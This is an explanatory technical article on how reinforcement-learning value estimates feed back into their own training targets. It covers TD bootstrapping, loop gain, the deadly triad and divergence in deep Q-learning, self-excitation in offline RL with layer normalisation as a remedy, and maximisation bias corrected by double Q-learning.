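# Feedback loops between learned value estimates and the training signals that update them

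## How does a learner's own estimate enter the signal that trains it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Many of these programs also learn to predict how much score is still to come. They train these predictions on numbers computed partly from the predictions themselves, which creates a feedback loop. The loop can remove errors in the predictions, preserve them, or make them larger, and simple arithmetic shows which to expect.

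For a robot that cleans an office building, a state is a description of its situation, such as its position and battery charge. An action is anything the robot can do in that state, such as turning left or heading for the charger, and the policy is its rule for choosing actions. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that its training uses as the measure of success. The designers might set the reward to 10 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else.

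Rewards often come late, so the total over time matters. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, scales down a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 from one step away and as 8.1 from two. The return is the sum of all later rewards, scaled down in this way. The true value of a state is the average return that follows it under a given policy, and a value estimate is the learner's current prediction of that average. A learner can keep one estimate per state, or one for each action in each state. It never observes the true values, so it has to build its training signal from the rewards it receives and the estimates it already holds.

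### Waiting for the outcome, or using the next guess

Suppose the learner has just left state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Training will move the estimate V(s) some way toward a number, the training target. The direct method, which researchers call Monte Carlo, waits until the episode is over, adds up the discounted rewards and uses the actual return G as the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

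Here α is the step size, the fraction of the gap that one update closes.

The other method starts from the fact that the return from s equals r plus γ times the return from s′. The same holds for averages, so the true value of s is the average of r plus γ times the true value of s′. The learner does not know that second true value, but it has an estimate of it, and it can put the estimate in:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

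This is the temporal-difference (TD) update. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which neuroscientists have compared with brief signals from dopamine cells. Building a target partly from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, explains that the TD target is an estimate both because it uses one sampled step instead of an average over many and because it uses V(s′) instead of a true value.

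Take a chain of three states in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to the end. Only the last step pays, and it pays 10. With γ at 0.9, α at 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0, the two methods produce these estimates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Monte Carlo, after episode 1 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| TD, after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Monte Carlo, after episode 2 | 6.08 | 6.75 | 7.50 |
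| TD, after episode 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| Monte Carlo, after episode 3 | 7.09 | 7.88 | 8.75 |
| TD, after episode 3 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |

TD learns more slowly than Monte Carlo in this example. In episode 2, B's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 9, because C's estimate is still 5 instead of 10. A learns nothing until episode 3, and the correction then reaches it gradually. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error at a state equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onward. In episode 1, the TD errors at A, B and C are 0, 0 and 10, so A's Monte Carlo error is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

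### Why accept a self-made target?

One reason to train on the learner's own estimate is that it is available immediately. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagines a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives a 50% chance and on Tuesday 75%. On Tuesday, a TD method raises its predictions for days like Monday. A conventional method has to store the whole week's predictions, wait for Saturday, and then adjust Monday's according to whether it rained. Tasks that never end have no final outcome for a conventional method to wait for.

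The larger reason is that Monte Carlo targets are noisier. If the last step of the chain instead gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal chance, the true values stay the same, but A's Monte Carlo target is either 16.2 or 0, never the correct 8.1. A TD learner with an accurate estimate of B gets a target of 8.1 every time. If its estimate of B is 5, A's target is 4.5 every time. Statisticians call the scatter variance and the steady error bias. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes TD as deliberately accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, while the variance stays low.

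A learner's own estimate can be a better training target than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player has learned from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a position never seen before, goes from it to the bad one, and wins anyway. Because the win was luck, it is better to rate the new position as bad, based on the estimate for the position that followed, than as good, based on the outcome.

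Sutton also tested the idea on random walks along a row of seven positions, where the task was to predict the chance of finishing at the right-hand end. When the methods were trained repeatedly on the same ten walks until their predictions stopped changing, one-step TD was the most accurate and the outcome-based rule the least. With a single pass, a blend of the two did best because one-step TD passes information back slowly, as in the table above.

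TD's advantage over Monte Carlo depends on the problem. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) give the example of a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout. Each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through, and a tenth of those buy. Monte Carlo ranks the designs using only about five sales each. TD uses all 5,000 visitors who reached the checkout to estimate the value of reaching it, then multiplies that value by each design's click rate. In their simulation of a 120-step process, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's, and TD was up to 100 times better at estimating the difference in value between two states. The advantage disappears when paths from different starting points never meet.

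*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) proves that, for a learner with a separate table entry per state, TD's long-run variance never exceeds Monte Carlo's. The result addresses a puzzle about the usual account, which is why noise doesn't build up through bootstrapping when a learner starts with correct values and keeps updating them. The next states' estimates already average over earlier trajectories, so a target that draws on several of them uses more experience. There is no gain if every sampled path leads to the same next state and that state has no more data than the first one. This fits with the checkout, where the shared state does have more data, a hundred pages' worth.

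### Three routes back to the learner

Bootstrapping, in which a learner updates one of its estimates using another, is the most direct way for an estimate to enter its own training signal. The textbook chapter gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects to need 35 more minutes. The new total is 40 minutes, so the commuter can raise the original estimate immediately, before finding out that the trip takes 43. Because the correction comes from the commuter's own second guess, any error in judging the rain's effect passes into the estimate for leaving the office.

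The three-state chain has no feedback loop, because B's estimate is used to train A's, but A's isn't used to train any other. If C led back to A instead of ending the chain, there would be a loop, because A's estimate would help set C's target, C's would help set B's, and B's would help set A's.

A learner's estimates can also affect its training signal through the data, because they influence which actions it takes and therefore what it observes. Suppose a diner's regular restaurant is worth a steady 5 out of 10. A new place is really a 7, but the first meal there happens to be a 3. The diner goes back to the regular place and keeps the estimate of 3 for years. The first target was not faulty, but the estimate stays wrong because the diner gets no more targets to correct it. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem in learners that always pick the same action in a given state. These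 learners see rewards only for that action and cannot compare it with the others.

The remaining way a learner's estimates can enter the training signal is by changing what counts as reward. For example, a student practising without an answer key might mark each answer by how confident they felt about it. Unlike the commuter's clock, which was an outside fact, the student's score comes from the same beliefs it is supposed to correct.

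### Loop gain and the external anchor

Two quantities describe all of these loops. Loop gain is how far the training target moves when the estimate it trains moves by one unit. The external anchor is any part of the training signal that the learner's own estimates cannot change. In the simplest case, with a single estimate V,

target = anchor + gain × V

A state that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself is a loop of this kind. Its anchor is the reward and its gain is the discount factor. In the table, V starts at 0 and takes the value of its target in each round. A gain of 1 means no discounting. A gain of 1.1 is too large for a discount factor, but other kinds of feedback can produce it.

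| Rounds | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 10 | 15.94 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 50 | 1,163.91 |

With a reward of 1 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate approaches 10, the only value that equals its own target (1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10). Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, so the error halves in about seven rounds, whatever its starting size. Chen and Maguluri (2026) survey the general theory in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. An update that shrinks the distance between any two estimates by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point and converges to it geometrically. TD learning is a noisy version of such an update. With noisy rewards and a fixed step size, their bound on the mean squared error falls to a floor proportional to the step size. Shrinking the step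 size over time removes this floor.

At a gain of 1.1, there is still a fixed point at −10, but estimates that start near it move away. An estimate that starts 0.1 units away is almost 12 units away after 50 rounds. Smaller steps slow this divergence but don't prevent it. With step size α, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − α(1 − gain), so an α of 0.1 reduces the factor from 1.1 to 1.01, which is still above 1.

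When the gain is exactly 1, an anchor of 1 makes the estimate rise by 1 each round forever. If there is no anchor, the estimate never changes, because every value equals its own target. The student without an answer key is in this second situation, and so, in effect, is the diner with the untested 3.

A loop can therefore settle on the right value, settle on a wrong one, or never settle. A gain below 1 guarantees only that it settles. Where it settles depends on the anchor and on anything else that enters the target. Suppose a student's work deserves 60 marks, the student believes it deserves 80, and the recorded mark is one-fifth the teacher's and four-fifths the student's own, so the gain is 0.8. The student's belief falls to 76, then to 72.8, and eventually converges to 60, even though the teacher's mark has less weight. But if the student adds five marks to each self-assessment, the belief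 stays at 80. This adds 4 marks to every target, and the loop multiplies them by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, which leaves the belief 20 marks too high. At a gain of 0.99, the multiplier would be 100.

TD can settle on a wrong value too. If one of the shop's page designs draws in people who click but rarely buy, the shared checkout estimate will make TD overrate that page, no matter how many visitors come. Sutton gives a similar case, where the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the new position. In both cases, the learner treats two different states as one.

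Real learners hold many estimates, and each can affect the targets of others. A matrix then replaces the single gain, and its entries give how far each target moves per unit change in each estimate. The matrix's eigenvalues play the role of the single gain, each being the factor by which one round scales a pattern of error that keeps its shape. If all of them are below 1 in size, repeated rounds shrink any error toward zero, though it may grow at first. If C leads back to A in the three-state chain, all three eigenvalues have size 0.9, and an error of 1 in A's estimate returns to A three rounds later as 0.729.

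Sutton's 1988 convergence proof, by the paper's account the first for any TD method, relies on this kind of shrinking. The tasks it covers have no discounting, so the shrinking comes from the fact that every sequence eventually ends. The chance that a sequence is still running after k steps falls to zero as k grows. Discounting has the same effect, and Cheikhi and Russo treat a discount factor of γ as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of stopping at each step. The proof also requires that the learner be able to adjust each state's prediction independently. When estimates share parameters, correcting one changes others, and an eigenvalue can exceed 1 in magnitude even though the discount factor is below 1.

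## When do value estimates trained on themselves settle, and when do they grow without limit?

A learner with a separate table entry for each state settles on the right values, apart from noise, as long as it keeps updating every entry and the discount factor is below 1. This guarantee doesn't hold when the estimates share parameters, and whether the learner settles can then depend on how often it trains on each state.

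### Why a table of separate values converges

Suppose a learner replaces a state's estimate with its average target, which is the average reward plus γ times the average estimate of the states that can come next. The true values satisfy the same equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward, so the state's new error is γ times the average error of the next states. If γ is 0.9 and two equally likely next states have errors of 10 and −4, the new error is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so if the worst error in the table is 10, the new error is at most 9.

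An update is a contraction if it shrinks distances by a fixed factor. Here the factor is γ, and the distance between two sets of value estimates is their largest gap at any state. The learner can update the states in any order. If γ is 0.9 and the largest error starts at 10, no error exceeds 9 once the learner has updated every state, and none exceeds 8.1 after another full pass. Updating one state a thousand times as often as another affects only how fast the errors shrink.

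The same argument applies to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and builds its target from the highest-valued next action. If no estimate is wrong by more than 10, the highest estimate is within 10 of the highest true value. Q-learning with a table can therefore safely learn about the best policy from data that some other policy produced, which is an example of off-policy learning.

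### What linear TD learning converges to

Most interesting problems have too many states for a table. Function approximation instead computes all the values from a smaller set of shared parameters. In the linear case, each state has a fixed list of numbers called features, and its value estimate is a weighted sum of them. For the cleaning robot, the features might be its battery charge and its distance from the charger. Two weights would then determine the value estimate for every state.

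*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 if the learner trains on states as the policy visits them in one endless run. Earlier proofs mostly assumed as many parameters as states.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy treat each round of learning as two operations. The learner computes a target for every state, then finds the weights that best fit those targets. The second operation, called projection, is necessary because a few weights usually can't match all the targets at once. They measure distance by averaging the squared differences over states, weighting each state by its share of visits.

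Computing the targets multiplies this distance by at most γ, because averaging over next states cannot increase a mean square and the weighting stays the same from one step to the next. The weighting stays the same because, over a long run, each state appears as a next state as often as a current state. Projection with the same weighting never increases the distance. The two operations together are therefore a contraction, so the estimates converge to the one set of values that equals the projection of its own targets.

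The values TD converges to are generally not the best fit to the true values, but the same two facts limit their error. They differ from the best fit by at most γ times their own error, so their error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the best fit's, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. The best fit is a projection, so its error is at right angles to the set of representable values, and Pythagoras's theorem tightens the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 for the same γ.

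If the learner samples states in different proportions from those in which the policy visits them, the projection weights states by the sampling proportions, but the update is only guaranteed to shrink distances under the policy's own weighting. Together, the two steps can then increase the distance, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the estimates can diverge. This explained why researchers had found both convergence proofs and counterexamples for what looked like the same algorithm.

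### Two states and one weight

A small example shows how the estimates can grow without limit. State A leads to state B with a reward of 0. A single weight w sets both estimates, w for A and 2w for B. All the true values are 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right. Each TD update changes w by the product of the step size, the TD error, and the change in the trained estimate per unit of w, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

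Let the discount factor be 0.99, the step size 0.1 and the starting weight w 10. A's estimate is 10 and B's is 20, so A's target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The TD error is 9.8, and the update raises w to 10.98. This also raises B's estimate to 21.96, so A's target rises to 21.74 and the TD error grows to 10.76. If the learner keeps training on this step alone, every update multiplies w by 1.098.

If a table stored each state's value separately, there would be no loop, because B does not lead back to A. The loop arises because the two estimates share a weight. When A's estimate moves by one unit, B's moves by two, so A's target moves by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 units. This ratio, the loop gain, is above 1 for any discount factor above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

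Suppose B's only step ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the learner trains on this step as often as on A's. With w at 10, B's target is 0 and its TD error is −20. The update is 0.1 × (−20) × 2 = −4, while A's step still contributes +0.98. If the learner applies both changes together, w falls to 6.98. Each round multiplies w by about 0.70.

| Rounds | w, training on A only | w, training on A and B equally |
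|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.98 | 6.98 |
| 2 | 12.06 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 25.47 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1,071.81 | 0.00 |

Training on A and B equally often doesn't always stop w from growing. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's version, B usually leads back to itself and only sometimes ends the episode. If the chance of ending is 0.1, B's average target is 0.9 × 0.99 × 2w, or 1.78w, which is not far below its estimate of 2w. Training on B therefore reduces w by only 4.4% per update, while training on A raises it by 9.8%. To keep w from growing, the learner needs about 2.25 updates of B for each update of A. A learner that follows the policy makes ten on average, because each episode passes through A once and then stays at B for about ten steps.

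In *TD Convergence*, Asadi, Sabach and colleagues analyse the same example using two forces. The target force is how strongly the current weights push the target, and the optimisation force is how strongly training pulls the new weights towards fitting that target. The loop gain is the ratio of the target force to the optimisation force, which is a matrix when there are many weights. In the linear case with exact fitting, the learner converges if and only if all the eigenvalues of this ratio are below 1 in magnitude. With the numbers above, this means A must get less than about 31% of the updates. Following the policy meets this condition by giving A about 9%, but many other sampling schemes might meet it too, and Asadi and colleagues point out that some of them converge faster than following the policy.

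### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto gave the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. All three are present when the learner trains only on A. Removing any one of them fixes this example:

- With separate table entries, raising A's estimate would leave B's alone.
- With Monte Carlo targets, A's target would be the actual return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.
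- With on-policy training, the learner would also train on B, often enough to pull w back down.

The triad makes divergence possible but not certain, since the learner that trains equally on A and B can converge even with off-policy proportions. Removing one element doesn't always prevent divergence, either. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator for which TD learning diverges, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites their work to support the claim that two elements of the triad may be enough to cause divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

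Each element is also hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation. Bootstrapping reduces noise and lets learning start before the outcome is known. Off-policy learning lets a program reuse old data, learn from demonstrations, and explore with one policy while it evaluates another.

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample showed that value estimates can diverge even when the weights can represent any set of values exactly. It has seven states and eight weights. Six of the states have estimates of the form 2wᵢ + w₈, each with its own wᵢ, and the seventh has the estimate w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are 0. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the data come from a policy that visits all seven equally often. Six-sevenths of the training therefore resembles the step from A to B, because w₈ counts once in the estimate and twice in the target. Training on the seventh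 state could reduce w₈, but that state gets only a seventh of the training. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size.

*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) attributes this divergence to how the states are weighted. A common correction for off-policy data multiplies each update by the probability that the evaluated policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the policy that collected the data would take it. In Baird's example, this ratio is 7 for moves to the seventh state and 0 for all others. The correction accounts for the difference in how the two policies choose actions, but it doesn't change how often the learner trains on each state.

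In *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) gave more weight to updates at states that the evaluated policy would reach more often. They showed that this makes the average linear update stable with off-policy data.

Another approach is to replace the TD update with gradient descent on a fixed measure of error. The TD update is not gradient descent because it treats the target as a constant, even though the target also depends on the weights. In the two-state example, gradient descent on the squared TD error would lower w, because raising w widens the gap between A and its target. But when next states are random, an unbiased version of this update needs two independent next states from the same starting state, and a learner without a simulator usually sees only one. Gradient-TD methods avoid this problem by using a second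 set of learned weights and a different error measure, the distance between the estimates and the projection of their targets. With linear approximation, these methods are stable and reach the same solution as TD whenever TD converges.

Patterson and colleagues say practitioners have mostly ignored both remedies because they are complex and perform poorly. A stable method can also settle on bad values. With off-policy weighting, the solution that gradient-TD methods are designed to find can be arbitrarily far from the true values, although a careful choice of weighting restores a bound on this error. Patterson and colleagues extended the gradient approach to neural networks and reported more stable results than earlier methods on four control problems.

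### How often did deep Q-learning diverge?

The deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, combined all three elements of the triad and still worked. It used a neural network for function approximation, bootstrapped after a single step, and trained on a stored mixture of experience from its past policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues investigated why by training 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 games, using networks that are small by current standards.

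The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues called it "soft divergence" when an estimate passed this limit during a run. This happened in 61% of runs with basic Q-learning. Estimates often climbed above a million, but they usually came back below 100, and no run ended in numerical overflow.

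Changing the strength of each element changed the rate of soft divergence:

- **Bootstrapping:** A learner can add up several actual rewards before it uses an estimate. With n rewards, the discount on the estimate is γⁿ, which for ten steps at 0.99 is about 0.90. Going from one step to ten reduced soft divergence in basic Q-learning from 94% of runs to 21%.
- **Off-policy learning:** Training more heavily on stored steps with large TD errors moves the data further from what the policy visits. At the strongest setting, the rate rose from 52% to 77%.
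- **Function approximation:** The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. Soft divergence instead rose from 53% of runs with the smallest networks to 67% with larger ones, although the larger networks played better.

One variant combined a target network (a delayed copy of the value network) with a correction for the bias from choosing the highest estimate. Around 10% of its runs produced unrealistic values. Agents with unrealistic values tended to play badly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. Their estimates were too high but still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

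### Self-excitation in neural networks

The DQN experiments measured how often estimates diverged but did not explain what happens inside the network. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain divergence in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot try new actions. Divergence is especially common there because the target uses the highest-valued next action, which may never appear in the data, so no reward ever corrects its estimate.

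Their analysis depends on how far training on one input moves the network's estimate for another. The neural tangent kernel measures this. For two inputs x and y, it is k(x, y), the inner product of the gradients of the two estimates with respect to the network's parameters. Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state together with its highest-valued action. For very small steps of size η, one update changes the TD error as follows:

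new error = [1 + η(γk(x*, x) − k(x, x))] × old error

In the two-state example, the gradients are 1 for A and 2 for B, so k(A, A) = 1 and k(B, A) = 2, and the formula again gives 1 + 0.1 × (1.98 − 1) = 1.098. The error grows if γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x), because training then raises the target more than the estimate. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. The loop gain is γk(x*, x)/k(x, x).

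A real data set has many recorded steps, and training on one affects the others. With u as the list of all their TD errors, the recursion becomes

uₜ₊₁ = (I + ηM)uₜ, where M = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

I is the identity matrix. G(X, X) holds the kernel values between every pair of recorded inputs, and G(X*, X) holds the values between the next inputs and the recorded ones. The largest eigenvalue of M is the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. If SEEM is positive, some pattern of errors grows. The threshold is 0 rather than 1 because SEEM measures the change added at each update.

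The formula also shows why on-policy data help. If the policy chooses actions much like those in the data, X* is close to X, and M is close to −(1 − γ)G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues. Yue and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with different discount factors. Runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM surged.

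### How fast the estimates grow

With a linear approximator, runaway estimates grow exponentially. Neural networks can do worse, because the kernel grows along with the weights. In a network with L layers of weights and simple piecewise-linear units, doubling every weight multiplies the estimates by about 2ᴸ and the kernel by about 2²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Larger estimates therefore make the next update's growth factor larger too. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, Yue and colleagues derived this law for the size of the errors after t steps:

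size of u ∝ 1/(1 − ct)^(L/(2L − 2))

The constant c depends on the step size and on SEEM. The denominator reaches 0 at t = 1/c, so the errors become infinite after a finite number of steps. For two layers the exponent is 1, so a plot of 1/size against time should be a straight line that falls to 0.

They checked this on a toy problem because divergence on standard tasks happened too fast to follow. An agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, every reward is 0, and the data are 100 random state-action pairs. The network had two layers and 200 hidden units. They fitted a straight line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500 and extended it to predict failure at step 605. When they continued training, the network's output became undefined at that step. On the fitted line, the error was only about 7 at step 500 and 13 at step 550, so the estimates alone would have given little warning.

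Most practical systems use the optimiser Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a growing gradient no longer produces growing steps. The parameters move at a constant speed, so their size rises in proportion to time and the estimates of an L-layer network rise as tᴸ. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline control tasks, the estimates of diverging three-layer networks grew roughly as the cube of time. Adam slows the growth but does not change the condition for divergence.

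### Why layer normalisation helps

Self-excitation can occur only if the kernel is large between recorded inputs and distant ones, as it is in ordinary networks. Far from its training data, a network of piecewise-linear units behaves like a straight line, so a small change in the slope near the data becomes a large change far away. In a two-input example, changing the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

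Training raises the value estimates of extreme actions the most, so these actions are chosen as the highest-valued and set the targets for the next round, which raises their estimates again. Yue and colleagues found that in diverging runs, the chosen actions were almost as extreme as possible, while the recorded actions were much less extreme.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, so scaling up a distant input has almost no effect on what later layers receive. Yue and colleagues showed that, in a two-layer network, the kernel between a data point and an increasingly distant one grows in proportion to the distance without normalisation but stays below a fixed limit with it. On a simulated walking task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the value estimates stable, while weight decay and dropout, two common ways of restraining networks, did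 not. Layer normalisation also made a linear learner converge in Baird's counterexample.

Layer normalisation improved performance most when data were scarce. The researchers took nine simulated movement data sets and kept only 1% of the recorded steps. Value estimates then diverged in every algorithm they tested, including ones designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. Adding layer normalisation raised the total scores of two of these cautious algorithms, CQL from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full data sets.

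Another way to prevent divergence is to force the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour, but this can hurt performance when that behaviour is poor. In a large maze task, a weak constraint allowed the values to diverge after a promising start, and the score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the values stable but made the agent imitate data that seldom reached the goal, so it never got out of the maze. Combining layer normalisation with the weak constraint kept the values stable and the score consistently good. Across six maze tasks, the average score rose from 29.6 to 73.1, and to 80.8 when the researchers also trained the policy more often on successful trajectories.

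### What the analysis assumes

The theory assumes very small update steps and no target network. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the highest-valued actions stop changing and the kernel keeps the same shape while its size changes. Yue and colleagues observed this steady state in all their environments, but they don't know why it arises. Their argument for layer normalisation covers individual kernel values, and they call the step from those values to a lower SEEM intuitive rather than rigorous.

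The DQN estimates may have been able to recover because the assumption about the kernel's shape did not hold for them. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the recovery by adding a learnable offset u to the two-state example, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values rose sharply and then returned to 0. With u = 0, the kernel formula shows that the gain of A's loop falls from 0.99 × 3/2 = 1.49 when w is 1 to 0.99 × 102/101, just under 1, when w is 10. The gain falls because more of the learning passes through the offset as w grows, and the offset moves both estimates equally. In Yue and colleagues' steady state, the gain stays the same as the estimates grow, so the growth continues.

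Unlike an offline learner, DQN also keeps collecting data. If it overrates an action, it will probably try that action and record what follows. Yue and colleagues exclude learners that collect new data from their theory because the new data keep changing the kernel, but they did test layer normalisation on two simulated robots that learned from their own experience. The standard algorithm scored close to zero without a slowly updated copy of the value network. Adding layer normalisation raised its score to match the version with the copy.

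## What does choosing the highest estimate do to the target and to the data?

Q-learning puts its highest action estimate into the training target, which makes values too high on average. It also usually takes the action with that estimate, and this determines which of its errors the data can reveal.

Write Q(s, a) for the estimate of action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the target is

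r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′.

### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 5.5, because it is 4 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 6 otherwise. This is called maximisation bias, and it occurs because a learner that takes the highest estimate tends to take one with a positive error. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

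Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. On average, n random points divide that interval into n + 1 equal gaps of 2ε/(n + 1). The highest point lies one gap below the top, so the maximum is too high by

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

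An Atari controller has 18 possible actions, so the maximum adds 17/19 of ε, or about 0.895ε. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces this to 0.89ε in the target. If the same thing happens at every later step, the next state's estimates already contain a bias B before the maximum adds to it. Then B = 0.99 × (0.895ε + B), which makes B about 89ε. The loop gain is still 0.99, so the estimates settle, but at values that are too high.

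The figure of 89 is an upper limit. The bias disappears at any state where the best action leads by more than 2ε, because no combination of errors can then change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and close to zero in board games with few good moves.

If every estimate rose by the same amount, the learner would still choose the same actions. The bias causes problems when it is larger than the real differences between values. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and none before it, values should rise along the path to the goal. But if each maximum is too high by c, and the next state has value V, the current state's target is γ(V + c), which can exceed V. Thrun and Schwartz concluded that Q-learning should fail if the discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + c). With five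 actions and ε at 0.1, the limit is about 0.94. Even if only the estimate furthest from the goal is inflated, a 60-step path with five actions requires ε below 0.0094, whatever the value of γ. In their simulated robot task, the best of six function approximators failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the weaker ones often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although the largest final reward was 1.

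Random rewards cause the same bias when values are stored in a table. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, simulated roulette with 170 possible bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, and the option to quit for $0. Every bet leads back to the same state, so a lucky win on one number enters the targets of all the other bets. After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Q-learning eventually converges to the right values, but it was slow here because the step size was 1/n at the nth update. With a loop gain of 0.95, that schedule removes less than half of an early error in 100,000 updates. A step size that shrank more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60, still high enough that the player would keep betting. Changing how the learner explores doesn't remove the bias either. *ADDQ*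 (2025) proves that in a simple one-choice task with normally distributed rewards, every rule that explores enough leads to at least a minimum amount of overestimation.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two tables, A and B, and train them on separate experience. To update A, the learner selects the action with the highest estimate in A for the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action in the target. To update B, it swaps their roles. When updating A, the learner still tends to select actions that A overestimates, but B's errors average out because they are independent of A's.

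If the actions differ in value, using B's estimate of A's choice makes the target too low on average. A's estimates are sometimes higher for the worse action, and B's estimate of that action is correct on average. The table below gives the average result when every estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Its last row uses the lower of A's and B's estimates for the action that A chose.

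| | Actions worth 5 and 5 | Actions worth 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest single estimate | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| A chooses, B scores | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| A chooses, lower of A and B | 4.75 | 4.50 |

This independence is hard to get in a deep network. Double DQN, the correction used in the DQN variant that produced unrealistic values in only about a tenth of runs, chooses actions with the current network and scores them with the target network. The target network is a delayed copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates on different batches of experience, with each scoring the other's choices. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games. In their main version, the two sets share most of their layers. A version with completely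 separate networks overestimated much less and usually underestimated. This suggests that shared layers carry some of the error from one set to the other, although the two versions also differed in how much data trained each layer.

Robots that control their joints have a continuous range of actions, so the learner can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions that another network, the critic, rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under some basic assumptions that this also produces overestimation, even though the target doesn't take an explicit maximum. The method also creates a feedback loop, because if the critic overrates a poor action, the next update moves the actor towards it, and the inflated rating then enters the target.

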